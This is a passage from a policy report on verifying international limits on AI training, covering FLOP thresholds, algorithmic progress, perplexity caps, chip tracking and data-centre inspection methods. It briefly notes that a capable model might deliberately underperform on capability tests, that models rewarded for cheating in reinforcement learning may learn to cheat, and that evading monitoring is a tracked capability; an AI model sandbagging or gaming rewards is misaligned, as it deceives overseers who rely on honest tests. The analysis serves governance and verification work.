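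A better-funded cheat could link several small clusters. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in a month takes about 380 chips at the same speed, or 24 clusters of 16, which would cost about $12 million at 2025 prices. To prevent this, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, are joined by a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job. It also limits a cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, since small clusters with a lot of memory would be more useful for training spread across many sites. Running one job across two basements over an ordinary internet connection would still be illegal, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it.

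### How better methods erode the limits

A fixed limit on computing allows more capable AI as methods improve. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years is equivalent to a run of *C* × *r*ᵗ operations today. With *r* = 3, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations after three years would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today.

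Some of this has already happened. The limit was based on the methods of mid-2025, and at 3× a year, 16 months of improvement makes the same amount of computing power more than four times as effective. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with current methods should therefore produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-R1, a level of capability the limit was supposed to rule out.

The 3× estimate may also be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time that companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Part of the rise comes from bigger training runs, so the faster growth doesn't show that methods are improving twice as fast. Epoch AI uses data on the computing used to train models to separate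 the effect of bigger runs from that of better software.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR's uncertain estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic is consistent with this.

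If methods improve twice as fast, two years of progress at the old rate of 3× a year fit into one, and the new rate is 3 × 3 = 9× a year. The table compares these two rates with a much slower rate of 1.2× a year, which a successful ban on research might achieve.

| Yearly improvement in methods | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years | Years until it matches a 10²⁶ run today | Years until one chip does the work of 16 |
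|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 | 15 |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 9× | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 | 1.3 |

At either of the faster rates, a limit meant to last for decades would have to be lowered almost every year. The 16-chip rule would also have to tighten, and would soon have to cover home computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. At 3× a year, a home computer could do the work of today's 16 chips after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

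These rates come from an industry that spends huge sums on experiments, and a halt would end most of them. Researchers often have to try a method at large scale to learn whether it helps, and a 10²⁴ limit would make that illegal. Progress would probably slow even without a ban on research, but nobody knows by how much.

McCandlish's disclosure also makes large violations look easier to hide. At the speeds used above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 6,400 H100s for six months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100s, so they might miss one just large enough for this run. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees a particular problem for Plan A, which would publish companies' algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails if the best methods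 run on modest hardware. Another user replied that McCandlish spoke only of "most" Claude models and that the largest probably used more. That correction is fair, but the smaller models were also at the frontier.

Anthropic has reached a milder conclusion than MIRI. It supported a California law that used 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has urged regulators to use 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish pointed out that a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the models behind the attack on Hugging Face unregulated. Anthropic's proposed threshold is ten times MIRI's, and crossing it would only subject a developer to regulation, whereas crossing MIRI's would generally be illegal.

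### Why the draft restricts research

An agreement that limits only computing will eventually fail if better methods undo the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but would do it anyway. One reason is that methods improve steadily, and another is that a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at once. Inspectors who see methods improving by 3× a year have time to lower the limit, but they might get no warning of a sudden advance. Somebody might also find a way to build AI without deep learning that needs far less computing, in which case inspectors counting chips would be monitoring the wrong thing.

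The MIRI draft covers research of several kinds:

- training methods that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose AI, or greatly reduce the computing it needs
- ways to spread training over many separate sites
- faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them

Some of this work would be illegal, and the rest could continue if the technical body monitored and reviewed it. The draft explicitly permits medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, as long as the research doesn't also advance general AI or make cheating easier to hide. A hospital could train a model to find tumours in scans, but its engineers couldn't publish a method that halves the cost of training a chatbot.

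A domestic agency in each country would enforce these rules. To check on one another, governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this could work because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. MIRI also cites a centre that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War. People with rare skills are a risk if they have no income, and employing them costs less than monitoring them.

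The list of approved techniques gives inspectors another way to find illegal research. If a developer submits code for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and it uses a technique that isn't on the list, that suggests somebody has been doing prohibited research. The technical body would also test models trained in this range. If models of the same size kept getting better, it would know that methods were improving and could lower the limits. These checks would only catch developers who submit their code honestly or carelessly, because a secret project would use its discoveries somewhere else.

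### Scientific freedom and blurred boundaries

Bans on research have uncomfortable precedents. MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government used nuclear secrecy law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. AI would be harder to keep secret. Someone who reads about a training method may already have the chips to use it, whereas a bomb builder with the article would still need plutonium or enriched uranium. AI researchers have also published their methods for decades, so universities and companies worldwide would have to change how they work.

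Under the draft, officials would have to judge what counts as a "significant" increase in capability or a "dramatic" reduction in computing, often before the researchers knew whether their work would qualify. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. A reviewer that year would probably have seen a narrow and useful application and approved it. A stricter reviewer who wanted to block anything that might become as important as the transformer would have to block much harmless work as well. The drafters expect the restrictions to do little harm outside AI, but admit that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

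Alignment research is hard to regulate under a halt because the halt is supposed to give people time for it, yet some of it also makes AI more capable. Learning how a model works inside can reveal how to train it more efficiently. Safety researchers helped to develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots far more useful and so more profitable. Reviewers could let such work go ahead in secret, but then fewer people could check it, and rival governments would wonder whether the secrecy was hiding banned research.

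Research restrictions can be useful even if their boundaries are vague, because they can still stop a company from employing a thousand people to improve its training methods. Most progress at the frontier comes from organisations of that kind. The 1.2× row in the table doesn't require a perfect ban. But if the boundary is vague, each side can accuse the other of cheating over work that the accused side sincerely believed was legal, so an agreement would need a procedure for settling doubtful cases quickly.

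### When AI does the research

The plan to watch a few thousand experts made more sense in 2025 than it does now, because AI agents do a growing share of research at the leading companies. Inspectors can't usefully interview these agents and shouldn't count on them to report an employer. A company that once needed 500 researchers for a secret project might now need 20 trusted people and a lot of chips, which leaves far fewer people who might reveal it.

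Scher and colleagues partly anticipated the problem of AI agents doing AI research. They write that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their framework concentrates on training because, they say, controls on use would be more invasive. Their draft lets everyone keep using existing AI. If existing AI can already do useful research, agents may legally do the reading, coding and planning, and only the result is illegal.

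The 16-chip rule doesn't solve this. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that an unmonitored cluster may have. Someone could therefore download a large open-weight model and use it privately to research training methods. The cluster would have little computing power left for experiments, though, and many ideas that look good in a tiny model fail in a large one. This limits how much one small cluster could discover, but hundreds of them together might discover quite a lot.

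Large projects are easier to monitor because they would run their agents in monitored data centres, where inspectors could ask for records of what the agents do. Companies that keep their weights private could train their models to refuse forbidden research and search users' requests for signs of it. These measures would require model owners to keep honest records and users to accept that someone might read them. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need such rules from the start, because the best existing models may already help AI researchers so much that limiting training would not be enough. Another option is to cap the computing power that companies use for research, which suits a slowdown better than a halt.

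### Testing what models can do

If computing power is only a proxy for capability, an agreement might measure capability directly. A cap on test results would remain effective as training methods improved, because it would apply however a developer reached those results. But inspectors can test a model only after it exists, and a halt has to stop the training run before then. Someone might also steal the weights before testing is finished.

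Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI gives MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as a typical example. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If a treaty had capped MMLU scores at 95%, every model since would have complied. Even a test that can still distinguish between models mainly ranks them. A ten-point gain could mean a small improvement or the difference between an AI that almost manages a cyberattack and one that succeeds.

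A developer facing a cap would also have a reason to do badly on tests deliberately, and a capable model might too. For these reasons, the MIRI draft uses tests only to decide whether its FLOP limits need changing. A slowdown, in which companies keep training more capable models, has to rely on tests much more.

### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a yardstick between computing and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the *i*-th token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

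loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as a random choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea within days. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up.

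Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity doesn't erode when companies learn to pretrain more efficiently, because a better pretraining method lowers perplexity just as more computing does. A METR employee known online as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this point in a reaction included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A developer can also watch perplexity fall during pretraining and stop before crossing the limit, which it can't do with an exam for finished models.

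But pretraining is only the first stage. Perplexity doesn't measure the reinforcement learning that companies do next, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI's own perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost everything OpenAI released in that period, including its reasoning models. Pretraining has improved a great deal since then, so a limit would restrict more now. Part of the apparent pause may also be a measurement artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens.

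Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks in it as a limit. The first is the missing stage of training. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives the scores on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability:

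| OpenAI model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o |

A loss limit set between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, much of which came from reinforcement learning. The MIRI limits cover reinforcement learning because they count it as training, but they don't cover the extra computing a model can use to think for longer after training.

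Kaplan's second objection is that companies could raise a model's perplexity without making it weaker, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to judge, such as an unusual way of splitting up text or a training goal other than predicting the next token. Auditors would have to read the company's code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to uncover hidden capabilities.

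The third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A model that can get its reward by cheating may learn to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to take, and each has some of the same problems as tests.

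Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which is far from certain, two years under a fixed limit would delay progress by about one year. Ivanov treats this as the longest delay a limit could achieve, because companies would shift money and staff to work the limit didn't restrict.

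Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, partly because companies could later amend a common standard. Their main worry is that a company could keep discovering better pretraining methods, leave them unused until somebody relaxed or broke the limit, and then catch up very quickly. They would therefore also limit progress in these methods. Outsiders would then have to inspect each company's research and decide which improvements count, much as the MIRI draft's reviewers would have to do under a halt.

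## Finding the chips and checking what they do

Limits on training are useful only if each government can check that the others obey them. Most plans begin with chips, which are harder to copy or hide than algorithms. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to start, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it.

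Under the MIRI agreement, governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and check what the owners do with them. Plan A proposes much the same. Checking how people use chips is of little value until governments have found nearly all of them, because inspecting declared data centres doesn't show what happens in undeclared ones.

### Finding the existing chips

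Most of the world's AI chips would be easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so honest declarations from these five companies would cover most of it. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing is in large data centres that owners could declare. But governments would have to check the declarations and look for chips the owners left out. Scher and colleagues propose combining the methods in this table.

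| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' declarations | Most chips at known companies | Anything an owner leaves out | Needs only a legal duty to report | Size and location of sites |
| Sales and supply-chain records | Who first bought a chip | Many later resales | Records exist, but many companies hold them | Customers, prices and volumes |
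| Satellite images and power use | Large sites and their growth | Small sites, and what any site computes | In use | Few from images; power data shows how busy a site is |
| National intelligence | Some sites that a government hides | Hard to know from outside | Long established | Whatever the spies find, and their sources if they share it |
| Challenge inspections at short notice | Whether a suspected site holds chips | Sites that nobody suspects | Familiar from arms control, but need an agreement | Anything else in the building |
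| Whistleblowers | Projects that insiders know about | Small, loyal teams | Could start now, with legal protection | Whatever the witness reveals |

A large site would be hard to hide from a foreign intelligence agency because it uses so much electricity. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Sixteen H100s would need only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same amount of computing is becoming harder to detect.

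The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how well outsiders can track AI data centers from space, since public information about them is often incomplete. Satellite images can show a new building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a model.

US export controls are a real-world test of how many chips get past restrictions when demand is strong. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

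Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of them from a single case. Adjusting for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. For this adjustment, Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and journalists notice between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a central guess of 25% that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both figures involve a lot of guesswork.

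Comparing records can expose a gap without showing where the chips went. In one case Epoch AI describes, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Investigators using public records can trace individual routes, but they see little of the total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese universities' purchases and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the H100's 2025 price of roughly $31,000, the purchases and shipments together come to fewer than 500 chips.

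An agreement might do much better than export controls have. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities have had little reason to look for them. If China signed an agreement, its government could order owners to declare their chips and could promise not to punish anyone for how they got theirs. But a government that wanted to cheat could hide chips more effectively than a grey-market broker can. The 3% figure is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't reliably predict how well an agreement would work.

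### How many missing chips are too many

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The remaining 1.5% would still be a lot of chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. If 1.5% of the chips sold were missing, that would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

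A hidden project's speed depends on how many chips it has, not on what share of the world's stock they make up. At the speed used earlier for 8-bit training, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them perform about 10²⁰. They would reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three hours and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

| Untracked H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
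|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.5% of China's stock | 9 hours | 39 days |
| 100,000 | 0.5% of the world's stock | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of the world's stock | 56 minutes | 4 days |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled to China | 26 minutes | 43 hours |

Astral Codex Ten's account could mean either 30,000 or 300,000, because it applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and then to China's. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a covert Chinese project is 0.5% of the world's computing, which falls between those two figures. For comparison, the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

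These times assume that the hidden chips work together efficiently. Putting 100,000 chips in one place would risk discovery through their power use, while scattering them would slow the work somewhat. A hidden project also has to run many smaller experiments to learn which large run is worth doing. These obstacles might turn three hours into several weeks, but they wouldn't protect a limit meant to last for decades.

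To make a 10²⁴ run take at least a year, governments would have to limit a hidden project to about 32 chips. They would need to track 99.9998% of the world's stock, which is far beyond what anyone thinks possible. For a 10²⁶ run, the limit is about 3,200 chips, which requires tracking 99.98%. Finding chips therefore can't enforce the MIRI limit by itself against a determined state. It can keep a secret project small, but the agreement then relies on informants, spies and restrictions on research to find the project or slow it down.

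Missing chips matter less under Plan A, because the legal projects keep advancing and a secret one has to catch up with them. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a rival with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway recursive self-improvement. That calculation predates Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 300,000 chips could finish a run of that size in four days. The final run is only part of the compute needed to develop a model, so the disclosure doesn't refute the estimate, but it does make it less reliable.

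Governments would also struggle to know whether they had reached 98.5%, because they would need to know the total number of chips to within about 1.5%. Epoch AI's published ranges for chip sales mostly span a factor of two, and even a 10% error in a stock of 20 million is two million chips. The manufacturers' own records would greatly reduce this uncertainty.

### Following new chips from the factory

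New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. Nvidia and Huawei are among the handful of designers, and companies such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China own the factories that can produce their chips. Under Plan A, the two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to compare the chips leaving the factories with those arriving at the data centres. Astral Codex Ten calls this part "easy". The audits would expose customers' names, production volumes and perhaps the share of chips that are faulty, which manufacturers treat as commercial secrets.

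Factory records can't show what happens to a chip after delivery, so auditors would have to recount installed chips periodically. Auditors would also need to cover small manufacturers. Epoch AI tracks chips from five large designers, which is fine for estimating the world's total but leaves gaps that would be unacceptable under a treaty.

Epoch AI notes that sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total stock. If that growth continued, a register that started with new chips today would cover most of the world's computing power within a couple of years, even if nobody found any old chips. This would help under Plan A, which keeps building data centres. A halt that also stopped chip production would leave the untracked share unchanged.

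Some chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner reveals only the chip's rough location and doesn't have to let anyone in. But someone who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere, and the method doesn't work on older chips that lack the feature.

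Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers a common objection to governments tracking computer hardware by comparing it to the rules for controlled medicines. Drug factories register and admit inspectors, pharmacies have to prove that they are secure, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, so the comparison is a fair answer to the worry about cost. It's less reassuring about leaks, since some controlled drugs reach the black market and a few hundred stray chips might do more damage than a few hundred stray pills.

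### Telling inference from training

Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Under the MIRI agreement, they would first check whether a data centre is running existing models or training new ones. Plan A's opening pause would probably use the same distinction.

Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips serving customers send mostly text out of the building. Governments could therefore hinder training but still allow the chips to serve customers by removing the fast network between racks and capping the speed of the remaining connections.

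Suppose each rack is limited to sending 10 megabytes a second. A rack producing a million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, needs only 4 megabytes a second, so the cap would not slow service to its customers. But a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send. Ordinary training exchanges updates thousands of times a day, so the cap would make it impractically slow. Inspectors could enforce the cap without reading anyone's data.

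Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, though, and nobody knows how well these would work across a frontier data centre under such a tight cap. Video needs far more bandwidth than text, so a site that generates video would need a looser cap, which would also leave more room for training.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. The model spends most of its time producing answers to practice tasks, which looks like ordinary inference until the developer uses the results to change the weights. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design published by MIRI, argues that checking only total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, won't be enough. Inspectors may have to establish which model is running and whether its weights have changed.

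### Inspectors, network taps and tamper-resistant chips

The available methods for doing this differ a lot in how soon they could be ready and in how much they would reveal.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't | Readiness in 2026 | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | What machines are there and what staff do with them | What unreadable or undisclosed code does | Ready once states agree | Potentially almost everything |
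| Sites limited to inference | That ordinary large-scale training is impractical | That no low-communication training takes place | Parts exist, but not tested at frontier scale | Very few |
| Network taps and recomputation | That sampled work matches the owner's account | Anything that bypasses the taps | Pilot systems | Few or many, depending on who controls the checking computer |
| Memory wipes | That a machine kept almost nothing from earlier work | What it did before the wipe | Early tests, slow on machines with disks | Very few |
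| Tamper-resistant chips | What code ran and how much computing it used | Anything on chips without the feature, or with broken security | Some features exist; complete systems are designs | Few, if the security holds |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for starting with human inspectors. Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", they would work beside a company's staff, question them, examine the machines and read internal records. They could also have AI agents, including the company's own, search those records for possible violations. The article likens hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to trying to take off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing.

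This could work well at a large company that follows the rules most of the time, where hundreds of people would know about a big training run. It would be harder at a government project with a small, loyal staff, or at a company whose AI agents do most of the research. If a company's own agents search its files, the company has some control over the search. Trusted outside agents would be safer, but they would read many secrets.

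Other designs try to let inspectors check work without seeing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The tap records only a short fingerprint of the traffic, called a hash, while the owner keeps the data. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash, and changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. Later, an auditor picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the data fits the rules.

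The facility can repeat a piece of the work to see whether it gets the same answer. If the owner claims that a particular model answered a particular question, for example, the facility runs that model on that question and compares the results. It only has to repeat a small sample. If a fraction *f* of the computing is illegal and the auditor checks *n* random pieces of equal size, the chance of picking at least one illegal piece is

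1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so an illegal run of 10²⁴ operations would be only 0.03% of its work. About 9,400 random checks would give the auditor a 95% chance of picking part of the run. A large data centre answers far more requests than that every day, so repeating 9,400 would take very little computing. But the calculation assumes that all the work appears in the record and that the facility recognises an illegal piece when it checks one.

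To make the record complete, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* adds a "Secure Gateway Device", which strips out hidden signals that a check of the data might miss. Engineers are also testing ways to stop a machine from secretly keeping the results of undeclared work. *Memory Wipes*, by the British hardware firm Amodo Design, describes a method for proving that a computer has erased nearly all its memory, even if the inspector doesn't trust the computer.

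The inspector sends a short seed from which the machine calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. Amodo's main processor could perform about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, but reconstructing a missing number would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers correctly and on time must therefore have stored the numbers, which leaves almost no memory for anything else.

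Amodo tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. From tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, it estimates that wiping one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours if the tray's disks must be erased too. Wiping the disks every day would therefore leave the machine no time for other work. Amodo is looking into moving the disks out of the racks, which might solve this. The firm also had to correct its first published times because it had left out part of the security requirement. Such mistakes are normal at this stage but would be serious in a treaty.

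Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two larger trials under way in mid-2026. Amodo was building a system of taps and recomputation around a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes what it finds, including the failures. Lucid's trial is probably more informative because the attackers control the test plan. Both companies stand to gain if governments buy verification equipment. A system that works on one rack may also run into new problems in a building that holds thousands.

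Chips could do some of the checking themselves. In a process called attestation, a chip uses its secret key to sign a statement about the software it's running, and an outsider can check the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk, describes the present technology as a "patchwork" and proposes extending it across a whole data centre, along with tamper-evident cameras and door controls that outsiders could check.

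*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a more ambitious design. A "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure and check the chip's work against agreed rules. It could, for example, count the operations that many chips perform on one job, as a FLOP limit requires. Manufacturers could build the processor into new chips, and the design includes a version for retrofitting existing ones. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop mechanisms of this kind because inspectors could then visit less often and owners could use their chips more freely. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access until the mechanisms are ready.

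China and the United States would each have good reason to be suspicious of a checking device designed in the other country, and would want to examine its design and take random samples apart. If an attacker still found a way around the device, every chip that relied on it might become untrustworthy at once. This risk is smaller with human inspectors, who also make mistakes but don't all make the same one at the same time.

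### When verification could be ready

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published the broadest study of what states could verify. The Oxford-led team took five families of possible agreements, worked out what each country would have to prove, and compared this with the available tools. They wanted their conclusions to survive bad luck, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

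- Developers can spread training over many distant data centres and lose very little efficiency, so small sites need checking too.
- Methods improve quickly, so a given amount of computing becomes much more dangerous.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail, without exposing it.

Their verdicts depend heavily on what an agreement regulates.

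| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
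| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" arise because a country that gives away chips or knowledge can't be sure how the recipient will use them later. Weapons are hard to check because they move around and because no army wants a rival to inspect the software in its drones.

The MIRI agreement and Plan A both depend on regulating what data centres compute. According to the study, compliance with such rules was impossible to verify in 2025, but this could change within a few years if governments installed special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and built a shared facility that both sides trusted to examine private data. Five years from the study's publication is the middle of 2030, and the AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, so an agreement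 that waited for the full system might come too late.

Others expect monitoring to be ready sooner. AI Frontiers proposes starting immediately with human inspectors. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, though its writer, Scott Alexander, had recently recommended grants to groups working on it. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

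These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different levels of secrecy. The Oxford team asked for a system that could check military work without revealing it. The AI Frontiers proposal would let inspectors see nearly everything, which requires little new technology but a lot of political goodwill. A government in a hurry could admit inspectors first and replace some of them with machines later. Aaron Scher helped write both the study and the MIRI agreement, so the study isn't a wholly independent check on the agreement, but its pessimistic assumptions make it a harder test than most advocates would choose.

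### What inspection gives away

Verification could expose a company's model weights, its training methods and its customers' conversations. These need different kinds of protection.

Weights are relatively easy to protect because they are so large. If a sealed checking facility can send out only 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes about 250 years to leak. A ten-page description of a new training method takes about four minutes, and private messages are just as short. Because a slow connection does almost nothing to protect ideas or conversations, the facility would also have to restrict what its results can contain.

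The need for checks that reveal nothing depends on the plan. Under Plan A, companies publish their training methods, so only customers' data and the weights need protection. Under the MIRI agreement, a developer shows the technical body its code before any medium-sized run, and the approved methods are supposed to be old ones. Amodei's pacing may have the greatest need for such checks, because the methods would stay commercially valuable and the companies would still be competing.

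If the inspectors own the computer that repeats the work, the company has to worry about what information they keep, and if the company owns it, the inspectors have to worry about whether the results are genuine. The Oxford team's shared facility is meant to satisfy both sides, and each would have to examine the building, the machines and the software. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a calculation followed the rules and reveals nothing else. At present such a proof takes vastly more computing than the calculation itself, though checking a random sample of calculations would reduce the number of proofs needed.

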